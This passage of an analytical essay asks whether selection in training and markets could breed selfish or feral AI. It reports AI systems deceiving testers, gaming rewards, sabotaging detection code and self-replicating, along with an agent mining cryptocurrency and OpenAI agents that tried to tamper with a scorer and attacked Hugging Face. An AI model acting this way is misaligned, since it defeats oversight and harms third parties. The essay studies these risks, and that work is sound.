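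These cases show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but they give less reason for optimism about AI. Airline passengers bear much of the risk themselves, and a crash is hard to hide. Someone who buys an AI system may profit from it while the risk falls on other people or takes years to appear. Much of the safety in both industries also came from regulation. Boudry attributes the safety of nuclear power largely to public fear, which he thinks has made the rules so strict that reactors are slow and expensive to build. So nuclear power is an example of politics overruling competition, and doesn't show that competition rewards safety.

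Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it has so many uses. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI might cause harm. Boudry and Friederich argue that wide use will also bring many kinds of testing and regulation, and they see no reason why any of it would favor selfishness.

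They also assume that the people selecting have some foresight. Darwin described an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like without planning to change the breed. Much of the AI market may work this way, since customers renew subscriptions because the AI suits them now, not to shape future AI. Their preferences may also change. Dog breeders probably came to like the traits their dogs already had, but AI, unlike dogs, can also persuade people with words. In 2025 work described in a press release on the news service idw, the evolutionary researchers Rainey and Hochberg point out that people train AI while AI shapes people's behavior, and that AI already influences who finds a partner or a job.

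### Can an AI fool its breeders?

Developers don't understand the inner workings of large neural networks well, but Boudry and Friederich argue that this doesn't make their choices blind, since breeders worked for centuries without understanding genetics. The breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but they were still choosing the traits they wanted.

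This is a fair answer to the charge of blindness, but it also shows the limits of breeding. In a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Unlike a poisonous potato, an AI system might become harmless only while someone is testing it, if it can tell when people are watching. This is why Hendrycks expects training to work poorly against selfish traits.

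Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument risks being circular. An AI that hides its selfish motives must already have some, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a truly Darwinian story requires the deception to last for many generations, while each generation becomes slightly more selfish and developers never manage to select against the trait. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

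Boudry and Friederich are right that deception can't explain the origin of the motive it hides. But Hendrycks' claim in the appendix is that if selfish traits arise, people will find them hard to remove. This isn't circular, because it is a claim about persistence, and the traits could have come from flawed scoring in training or from a system's reasoning about what would help it reach its goals. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without any gradual build-up of selfishness, but they leave such cases out because natural selection wouldn't be the cause. That is reasonable in a reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which requires training to find an influence-seeking policy only once.

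Deceptive behavior could also spread without a selfish motive, just as wing markings that fool birds can spread among moths that have no desire to fool anyone. Suppose that each honest agent leaves one copy per generation. Agents that always cheat would leave 1.1, but inspectors catch and delete a fifth of those copies, which reduces the number to 0.88. By accident, a third kind appears that cheats only on unmonitored jobs. It leaves 1.05 copies and the inspectors delete none of them, so it spreads fastest.

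If agents of the third kind, the careful cheats, start as 1% of an otherwise honest population, they make up half of it after about 94 generations. The inspectors have removed only the clumsy cheats. But cheating gives such a small advantage that the inspectors could reverse the trend by catching just 5% of the careful cheats in each generation. Human selection can therefore work even when most cheating goes undetected, provided that people look for hidden cheating and find some of it.

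### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took the evolutionary argument further in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. This is close to the distinction between domestication and going feral, but they thought comparing AI to domestic animals was falsely reassuring. Boudry answered them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a 2026 essay that Quillette also published under the title *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

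Tierra, an experiment in digital evolution, is an example of an ecosystem. Programs in a closed computer environment copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved among them, although nobody had selected for parasites. Müller and his colleagues thought some current AI research was moving toward this kind of ecosystem. They pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a programming agent, tests the new version, and adds it to an archive from which later versions can descend.

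Boudry objects that people are still breeding the agents in this system, because the agents reproduce largely according to their scores on programming tests that people chose. He is right that people control reproduction, though an agent could still score well by exploiting mistakes in the tests.

Müller and his colleagues also argued that breeders select animals for superficial traits, such as the color of their fur or the taste of their milk, while developers select AI for intelligence. They said that as AI becomes more intelligent, people lose the advantage that lets them stay in control. Boudry replies that decades of improvement have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. Neither comparison is very good. Breeders have also selected dogs for obedience, which directly affects how easy they are to control. A chess program has no information about its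 operators and no way to act against them, whereas an agent that writes software and uses the internet has many more opportunities to do so.

Another objection is that no one controls the breeding. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and change them, and some users will want a system that evades filters or attacks computers. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks that having a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If a criminal breeds a dangerous system, he would blame the criminal's intentions rather than blind evolution. He seems right about the cause, but a minority of dangerous systems could do great harm even if the typical AI stayed friendly.

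In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their position in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that developers can judge complex AI only by its phenotype (its observable behavior) and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports the point about rare failures, since one that happens once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests. If the system then does a million tasks a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

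In *What Does AI Want?*, his latest essay on the subject, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk. He repeats that breeders always worked this way until recently. That supports calling AI "domesticated", but it doesn't show that the process is safe. A developer's mistake may be in every copy of a popular system at once, rather than in a single litter of puppies.

Boudry also argues in this essay that language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text when the situation calls for it, just as they may profess love without feeling any. In his view, real deception has to serve something's interests. A moth's deceptive wing markings, for example, serve its genes, which become more common when the deception works. Boudry says that a language model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives. He cites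 the researcher Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, in which he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that seem deceptive and select against the behavior in later versions. If companies correct only the deception they notice, then successful deception does affect what spreads. His point about motives is stronger, because deceptive text alone doesn't show that a system has a lasting aim that the deception serves.

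### If AI goes feral

A domesticated population goes feral when it escapes human control and its members choose their own mates again. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself onto computers without permission and its copies did the same. If the copies also differed in ways that they passed on, natural selection could begin. Systems would then spread mainly by finding computers to run on and avoiding deletion, rather than by pleasing people.

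Both sides agree that this would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems competing in this way for many generations could come to seek dominance and resist shutdown, as Hendrycks fears. Müller and his colleagues add that attempts to destroy such systems could make them tougher, because those best able to evade the attempts would survive, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Reading Hendrycks made Boudry take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich, who had been more worried about AI than Boudry, came to worry less about evolution but still fears other kinds of disaster.

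A history of domestication might help for a while. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, whose ancestors were bred to be friendly, are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, reports that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, though many have gone feral anyway.

Boudry and Friederich also note that AI beyond human control might not evolve blindly, because a sufficiently intelligent system could plan its own successors, replacing our foresight with its own. They give this as a reason to doubt that natural selection will dominate the future. This possibility would reassure people only if the system planned with human interests in mind.

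Boudry now thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down the feral kind, rather than the end of the world. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He admits that humans are an exception, having driven several species of large animals to extinction, but those animals had no intelligent allies.

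Computer viruses are a weak precedent, since Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most don't mutate. A feral AI could also look for new ways around its pursuers, as a human hacker does. Boudry's defense requires obedient AI that is at least as capable as the feral AI, and people would have to be sure it was obedient.

The two sides disagree about how to weigh such uncertainty. Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry thinks this principle leaves out what people lose when they reject a technology, and he blames the principle for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

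### How well can AI systems copy themselves?

To go feral, or escape human control, a language model would need money, computing power, a copy of its own parameters, and a way to install that copy on another machine and keep it running. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 groups.

The UK AI Security Institute first reported results in 2025. The best of the seven models it tested had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. Ten tries is a generous allowance, since a system with only a 7% chance of success on each independent try will more likely than not succeed at least once. The models were good at renting computers online but struggled to pass the identity checks that many financial services require.

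The institute's most recent overall figures, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, cover models released up to October 2025. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the tests took place in simplified, controlled environments. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. Transformer, a news site, quotes the institute as saying that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The institute also warns that even a perfect score on *RepliBench* wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in reality, or that it would try.

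The weakness in the later stages matters because a system has to pass every stage. Suppose there are four stages and a system has a 60% chance of passing each one. It then completes the process in about 13% of its attempts. If each copy can make ten attempts before someone deletes it, it leaves about 1.3 new copies on average, and the population grows. If the chance of passing the final stage is only 20%, each copy leaves about 0.4 new copies and the population dies out. Improvement at a single stage could therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

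As of October 2025, the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Müller and his colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 study in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. These results may not contradict the institute's finding, since an experimenter can give a system a task that makes copying useful without telling it to copy itself. Müller and his colleagues agree that models' ability to copy themselves isn't yet a product of evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

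One commenter on Boudry's latest essay argued that the boundary had already collapsed, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. An escape alone doesn't create a feral population. The escaped systems would also have to keep making copies, and those copies would have to inherit differences that affected how well they spread.

*RepliBench* doesn't test for inherited differences of this kind. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. Such an assessment could catch a system in which the model never changes but its notes, instructions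 and tools change and are passed from one copy to the next.

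## Does the selection argument still depend on a theory of agents?

Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, and selection arguments appeal largely because they promise measurement. Hendrycks claims this advantage over earlier accounts of AI risk, which he says rely on "fragile mechanisms instead of robust processes". One such fragile mechanism is a training flaw that happens to make an AI value a means as an end. He thinks Lewontin's conditions establish that natural selection will distort the AI population, which makes the risk "a question of degree" rather than speculation. If he is right, someone who doubts that AI systems will have dangerous goals should still worry.

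The earlier accounts mostly rest on agent theory, meaning claims about what a capable goal-directed system would choose, given its goals and beliefs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states the central claim as a default tendency of agents with most possible final goals to seek power, at least if they are instrumentally rational, meaning that they take suitable means to their ends. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the case into the claims that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. Thorstad points out that instrumental convergence supports both claims. Its defenders use it to argue that AI systems would seek power, and also that alignment is difficult because it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

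Selection can take over some of this work, but a theory of agents returns in both Christiano's account and Hendrycks', at different points.

### Four claims about selection

The selection argument that people will lose control to influence-seeking AI depends on four claims: influence-seeking variants arise; training, testing or the market rewards them, or at least doesn't penalize them; they persist through retraining and replacement; and efforts to remove them fail. Christiano condenses much of this into one sentence at the end of his essay, writing that if powerful machine learning routinely introduces influence-seekers and people can't select against them, things probably won't go well.

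| Claim | What Christiano needs | What Hendrycks needs | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They arise | Training finds influence-seeking policies that understand the world well | Developers and users produce agents that differ in selfishness | Finding the trait in systems that nobody designed to have it |
| They are not penalized, or are rewarded | Influence-seekers score no worse than straightforward policies | Selfish traits cause wider copying | Comparing the scores, or the sales, of systems that differ only in this trait |
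| They persist | Later training leaves the policy in place | Later versions resemble earlier ones in this trait | Following the trait through several rounds of training or several releases |
| Removal fails | Influence-seekers outthink whoever is looking for them | Rivals keep using selfish agents, or people depend on them too much to stop | Planting the trait in secret and seeing whether investigators can find and remove it |

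The two accounts differ most on the claim about rewards and penalties. If researchers found that influence-seeking systems score exactly as well as straightforward ones, and that companies adopt both at the same rate, Christiano's account would still hold, because he says only that influence-seeking policies would "also score well". Hendrycks' account would lose its mechanism, because the exact version of Lewontin's conditions that he adopts requires a trait to be part of the reason an agent leaves more information behind.

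With this lighter requirement, Christiano has to assume more about how influence-seeking becomes common. A policy with no advantage doesn't become more common, so influence-seeking has to be common from the start or arise in a network that people then copy widely. He relies on the disputed counting argument to show that it might be common. Hendrycks can start with a rare trait, because a small advantage compounds. Under the replicator equation, a variant that begins at one in a thousand and does 2% better than the rest makes up half the population after about 350 rounds.

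Competition also plays a different part in each account. Christiano writes that influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate a system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". For Hendrycks, competition drives companies to choose agents with weaker constraints. Both could be right, since competition may stop any single pattern from taking over while favoring, across the whole population, whatever patterns compete well.

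The four claims are also connected, so multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities would be a mistake. A system that can work out that a good score brings influence can probably also work out when someone is testing it. Evidence of such understanding would make several of the claims more likely.

### The policy that wants paperclips

Christiano answered the charge of circularity with the example of a policy that scores well because it wants paperclips in the very long run. That policy closely resembles the maximizer of the classic argument, since it has a distant goal, identifies what would help, and acts accordingly. The instrumental reasoning now happens inside the policy that training selects.

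Christiano's paperclip reply seems to conflict with what he told John Maxwell four years earlier, that he mostly feared influence-seeking that emerges through selection. But the two comments answer different questions. The earlier one is about where a dangerous goal comes from. Nobody specified it, and the search happened upon a policy that has it. The paperclip reply is about why training keeps that policy. Selection therefore replaces the premise that developers gave the system a bad goal, but the argument still needs the premise that a system with a long-term goal would see that influence is useful and behave well to get it. Christiano doesn't draw this distinction himself, though it makes his comments consistent.

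The reply assumes a lot about the agent, because a policy scores well for the reason Christiano gives only if it has a distant goal, an accurate picture of its own training and reasonable judgment. A policy that wants as many paperclips as possible by this afternoon would neglect its task and score badly. One that wants them in the long run, but doesn't know that training alters policies that score badly, has no reason to do the task well. One that knows this but has poor judgment might try to seize a factory right away.

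Mallen and Shlegeris reach a similar conclusion with a causal graph, a diagram that shows which events cause which others. To predict whether training will favor a motivation, they find its aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim would also help the system keep its influence. For example, a system might want to see a high reward number in its log files. If it edits the files without changing the reward used in training, it gains nothing. If its best option is to pass the tests, it raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, and training strengthens it. The same aim can succeed or fail depending on what the system can do. They add that an aim well beyond the moment of selection, such as long-run paperclips, depends more on good decisions than an aim like passing the next test.

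Their model assumes less about agents than the classic argument does. It defines a "motivation" as anything in the network that favors actions it expects to lead to some result. Even a tendency to put a closing bracket after an opening one counts, so a motivation doesn't have to be a coherent long-term goal. But the model still includes expectations about consequences, and the paperclip policy needs far more of them than the bracket habit does.

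Carl Shulman's version of the argument seems to depend less on a theory of agents. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he wrote that systems which try to increase their power and numbers tend to do so, and that selection therefore favors them if people produce them and don't weed them out. He compared them to living things, which are adapted to survive and expand, as even a bacterium is without planning anything. However, a bacterium that expands leaves more bacteria, while training favors a policy that expands its influence only if doing so improves its score. Shulman's version therefore fits systems already in use better than it fits gradient descent, because influence can bring those systems more users and more copies.

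### A turn that nobody could rehearse

The theory of agents is clearest at the end of the story, where Christiano writes that influence-seeking systems stop behaving as intended "since their incentives have changed". That phrase describes systems that compare two futures and choose between them.

Some early readers recognized an old story in Christiano's scenario. A commenter called avturchin had suggested that machine learning systems fail at random, or slowly, by exploiting some measure of performance, rather than through relentless reasoning like the paperclip maximizer. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this caricatured the classic scenarios, and he matched Nick Bostrom's to Christiano's step by step. Bostrom's AI prepares in secret, makes a "treacherous turn" (it cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough), and then takes over. Christiano's systems game their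 tests to gain influence, come to prefer the aftermath of a catastrophe, and leave generals giving orders that have no effect. In a later review, Zack Davis came to read Part II in much the same way, except that many systems across society make the turn bit by bit, rather than a lone superintelligence.

On this reading, selection explains why so many of these systems exist and why they hold so much power, but it can't explain the turn itself. People can permanently lose control only once, so no earlier policy was selected for how it handled that moment. What the systems do then depends on how their policies generalize to a new situation. Kokotajlo and Davis don't make this argument, though it fits their reading. Mallen's 2026 clarification supports it with a different argument: the patterns that do best under selection all behave the same way while being selected, so their motives matter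 for what they do elsewhere.

Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a system without foresight, learning by trial and error to control a city's traffic lights. To reduce traffic jams, it might send drivers in circles, since moving cars don't count as a jam. If nobody had taught it that crashes are bad, it would have to cause several that were clearly its fault before it learned to cause only those that someone else would be blamed for. People would probably shut it off or seriously modify it before then. Hobson expected the resulting errors to be moderately minor, and such systems to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism. A planner could avoid crashes that were clearly its fault, because it could predict how people would react.

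If a few thefts like the one by the automated corporation in Christiano's story succeeded and other systems learned from them, a habit of defecting when oversight is weak could spread, and systems might then defect when a larger opportunity came. This would take less foresight than a treacherous turn, and the early thefts would give people warnings that a treacherous turn would not.

Christiano connects the deadliest outcome to goals inside the system. In a reply to Shulman, he said that if specifying goals were the only difficulty, developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people. He thought inner alignment or optimization daemons were the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone. Shulman objected that Christiano had described a counterexample elsewhere, an AI that corrupts its cameras so that the world looks good on screen. Christiano answered that this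 problem seemed radically easier to solve, because most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages where a weaker AI could notice something wrong and give a low reward. He accepted that this defense would eventually fail, but thought it would fail quite late.

After Vlad Mikulik answered that a system's own goal might permit influence-seeking, the commenter TurnTrout asked what happens if it doesn't. Nobody in the thread replied. To answer, we would need to know which goals training produces, which defenders of the classic argument also need to know.

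### Do weaker constraints give an agent more options?

Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better "because they have more options". The general principle behind this is that the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any subset of it.

Instrumental convergence relies on much the same principle. Money and freedom from interference give an agent more options, so they help with almost any goal. Hendrycks' argument can be read as applying this reasoning to lineages instead of individual agents. The only changes are that the owner's goal replaces the agent's, and copying replaces planning. Whatever a company wants done, a less constrained agent has more ways to do it, so companies copy that agent more often. Hendrycks doesn't draw this parallel, and presents fitness convergence as the alternative to instrumental convergence.

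The move reduces what we have to assume about the agent. It needn't want more options, or even know that it has them. But extra options help only if something ensures that the agent chooses well among them. The agent might have good judgment, which is an assumption about capable agents. Or companies might discard the agents that choose badly until only those with profitable habits remain. That requires only trial and error, but it produces a long series of failures that regulators can see, like the crashes in Hobson's city.

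Hendrycks sometimes gives both kinds of explanation for the same trait, as he does for self-preservation and power-seeking. He says that many agents will preserve themselves because they need to keep functioning to achieve their goals, which is an instrumental convergence argument. He also says that people are less likely to deactivate an AI entangled in a company's daily operations, an explanation that doesn't mention goals.

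Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside. They are right that it need not depend on natural selection, because it would apply even to an AI that had never evolved. But Hendrycks relies on both, so their reply doesn't address part of his case. Likewise, refuting instrumental convergence would not refute his argument about entangled AI.

### Dependence without a plan

The best argument for doing without a theory of agents is that selection can favor behavior without anyone planning it. Suppose 100 hospitals buy one scheduling system and 100 buy another. The first stores its records in a standard format, and 20% of its remaining customers leave each year. The second uses a format that is expensive to convert, so only 5% leave. After ten years, about 11 hospitals still use the first system and 60 use the second. Neither system wants anything, and the engineers may have chosen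 the second format because it was faster.

Hendrycks gives many examples of this kind. An AI might help build infrastructure so complicated that only AI can operate it. Another might imitate a dead relative so well that the family can't bear to delete it. Supervisors might check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a correction because checking costs money. Zvi, a commenter on Christiano's essay, thought algorithms were already gaining influence this way, because people pay attention to an influential algorithm and feed into it, which makes it more influential.

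Deception can also arise without a plan, because raters who reward answers they believe will also reward convincing falsehoods. We can explain all these cases using only facts about what people keep and reward.

This could be enough for the gradual version of the loss of control that Hendrycks predicts, in which evolutionary forces erode humanity and no single optimizer destroys it. If people couldn't run hospitals, banks and power grids without AI, they could lose the practical ability to change course even if nothing resisted them. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which sorts accounts of AI catastrophe by their technical cause and the path to disaster, allows for something similar, since one of its two paths involves the interaction of multiple systems rather than a misaligned power-seeking system.

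Still, depending on software is different from being opposed by it. The hospitals could pay to convert their records, or a government could order them to. The change might be ruinously expensive, and patients might suffer during it, but the scheduling software wouldn't hide the records or bribe the officials. Hendrycks notes that radiation from a nuclear meltdown may spread, but it doesn't try to spread or devise strategies against the people containing it. He says the problem becomes especially hazardous if AI systems intend to act selfishly, because a highly intelligent agent could anticipate people's plans and counter them. His conclusion that people could do little to contain such an AI therefore relies on a theory of agents.

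Selection can produce resistance without intention, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. But this takes repeated attempts at removal, with survivors each time. A country that tried to phase out entangled AI systems a few at a time, and gave up on the hardest cases, would be selecting for systems that are hard to remove. If it instead shut them all down at once, there would be no survivors to select.

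Unplanned selection explains less of Christiano's story. In Part I of his essay, systems that pursue simple measurable goals gradually push human judgment aside, and nothing in the early stages requires a system to seek influence. Later, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" collectively oppose large-scale attempts at repair. Some of this opposition could be as unplanned as the hospital software's behavior, but systematic opposition suggests that the optimizers can predict which reforms would lower their scores. Part II requires still more capability, because after a disaster powerful systems have to keep what they have gained while people try to take it back.

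Systems that plan only for a good score fall between these cases. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) examines how systems motivated mainly by doing well in training and evaluation might lead to human disempowerment. It describes them as notably safer in many ways than "classic schemers", which it treats as intelligent adversaries, and calls its analysis inherently speculative.

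### Which claims are easier to support?

Researchers can measure claims about selection one stage at a time, but a result from one environment may not hold in another. If a company found that its training penalized influence-seeking by 2%, a new set of tests might remove the penalty. People may also change their behavior in response to the findings. Evidence that awkward file formats keep customers from leaving might lead hospitals to insist on standard formats, or lead rival companies to adopt awkward ones. Selection might also stop being the right thing to study. Mallen and Shlegeris say their model may be of little use if huge amounts of AI labor go into deliberately shaping the motives of later systems.

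Claims about agents apply more widely. If agents with long-term goals have reason to avoid being shut down, this holds in any company and under any tests. But we can apply it to real AI systems only if we know something about their goals. *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles* quotes Richard Ngo's doubts about whether advanced AI will have large-scale goals and pursue influence even to extreme outcomes, and objects that the notion of an extreme outcome seems anthropocentric. The objection has some force, since a step that looks extreme to people might be ordinary to the system, but it doesn't establish which goals the system has.

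Selection and agent theory often appear in the same argument, and selection may be a reason to expect agents as well as an alternative to assuming them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann first argue from selection that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people because deception earns a higher reward. To reach a catastrophe, they add that these systems could learn goals that extend beyond their training and pursue them by seeking power. Boudry and Friederich doubt that markets will breed selfishness, but they accept that a truly Darwinian contest lasting many generations would produce AI systems with animal-like agency. They also mention a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems aware of their own situation, since such systems would be more powerful. They say we would have to regard these systems as agents in something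 close to the human sense.

A selection argument can use a weaker premise about agents than the classic argument. The classic argument has to cover agents with most goals, because it aims to show that power-seeking is the default. A selection argument can succeed even if only a minority of AI systems seek power, as long as something multiplies that minority or puts it in powerful positions. If one AI system in a thousand were a long-term planner with a suitable goal, AI systems would not seek power by default, but with the 2% advantage described earlier, planners would still become half the population. Without any advantage, they would remain one in a thousand, and the danger would depend on what they controlled. Neither Christiano nor Hendrycks puts the point this way, but it is probably the most that selection adds to the classic argument.

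Whether the selection argument still depends on a theory of agents varies with the outcome it is meant to explain. The argument that people will grow dependent on AI doesn't need such a theory. It needs evidence about training, markets and how people respond, so critics of theories of goal-directed AI have no special objection to it. The argument that AI will permanently seize control still partly depends on one. Selection could explain how suitable systems arose and became powerful without anyone intending it, but someone would still have to show that these systems have goals extending beyond their training, that they understand their own position well enough to wait, and that they would turn on people when waiting no longer served those goals. Meeting Lewontin's three conditions for selection doesn't establish any of this, since a population of scheduling programs can meet them too.

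## What have training experiments and incidents shown?

Researchers can now check some of the claims about selection against training runs and incidents. Much of the evidence comes from observing finished systems, which is limited evidence about selection because a system may have picked up a bad habit from the human writing it was first trained on, from examples its developers gave it, or from reinforcement learning. Of these, only reinforcement learning strengthens habits according to a reward. To show that training increased a behavior, researchers have to measure it before and after training. To show that the reward was responsible, they also have to train a similar system with a reward that doesn't favor the behavior.

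Rare behavior is especially easy to misread. If an agent did something strange in one of every 100,000 attempts, and training never changed that rate, its developers would still see about ten cases in a million attempts. They might well think that training was producing them.

### Does learning to cheat spread?

The clearest evidence concerns reward hacking, or earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as its developers intended. For example, an agent that is supposed to repair a program might edit the tests so that they always pass. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the trick as it would a real skill. Reward hacking isn't necessarily influence-seeking, since the agent may have no aim beyond the current task, but it could lead to worse behavior.

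Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model that had learned only to predict text information about ways to cheat, through extra documents or instructions, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never favored, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of misconduct, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

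In Sober's terms, training selected for cheating, and the other misconduct was a by-product. Preventing the cheating prevented most of the other misconduct. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, even though it still learned to cheat. Rewarding the same cheating could therefore produce quite different systems, depending on whether the model had learned to treat it as a violation.

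The experiment is good evidence that harmful traits can arise in training even when nothing rewards them. The results were mixed on whether those traits persist. Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such traits, because the researchers gave the model information on how to cheat.

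In 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The increase doesn't show that the reward favored such awareness. Knowing about a test isn't influence-seeking, but it matters because Christiano expects efforts to remove influence-seekers to fail once those systems understand how people are checking them, and a model that recognizes tests has some of that understanding.

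*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether reinforcement learning makes models seek power. It compares models trained to maximize reward on tasks, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. It uses InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for behavior such as copying oneself or avoiding shutdown. In one case, a model that was only supposed to make money tried to copy itself. But the models also differ in size, data and other training, so we can't tell what caused a difference between the groups. A stronger design would train copies of one model in both ways and give them the same test.

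### Resources that nobody asked for

The behavior of ROME, an open-source programming agent from a team at Alibaba, looks more like influence-seeking, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the times of the alerts matched episodes in its records when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had probed the internal network, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, and used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

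We would expect an influence-seeker to want money, computing power and a way out of the system it runs in. The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but if the tasks didn't need the cryptocurrency mining, it is unclear what the mining was instrumental for. An agent that runs a lot of code might also start mining because it had read about it, without any plan for the proceeds.

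The account also does not show that training made the behavior more common. It gives no rate for these events and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. The alerts were intermittent across several runs, with no clear pattern over time. If the reward had been strengthening the behavior, we would expect it to become more frequent during a run, though firewall alerts are a crude measure of this.

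ROME supports the claim that such behavior can arise without anyone designing it in. It also suggests why training might not penalize the behavior. *Let It Flow* notes that the first warning came from security monitoring, not from the training curves, which track the agent's scores. If the score depends only on whether the code works, mining on the side needn't lower it. The team later built tasks with hidden opportunities for unsafe behavior, along with examples of safe solutions, so that further training would favor agents that avoided the unsafe behavior.

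### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

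These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

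The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, so an honest agent would have had to fail those tasks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. Fortune describes the episode as an extended form of reward hacking.

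The agents took less than four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood researcher's own summary (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer they imagined, and broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about it.

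The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
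| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to help the agents understand the scorer rather than steal answers.

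We should treat the exact numbers with caution because the investigators had no time to check these classifications closely and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Copies of it had also joined the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. All 100 agents were participants, so we can learn little from their reasons about the much larger number of agents that never used the board.

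### Influence or a better score?

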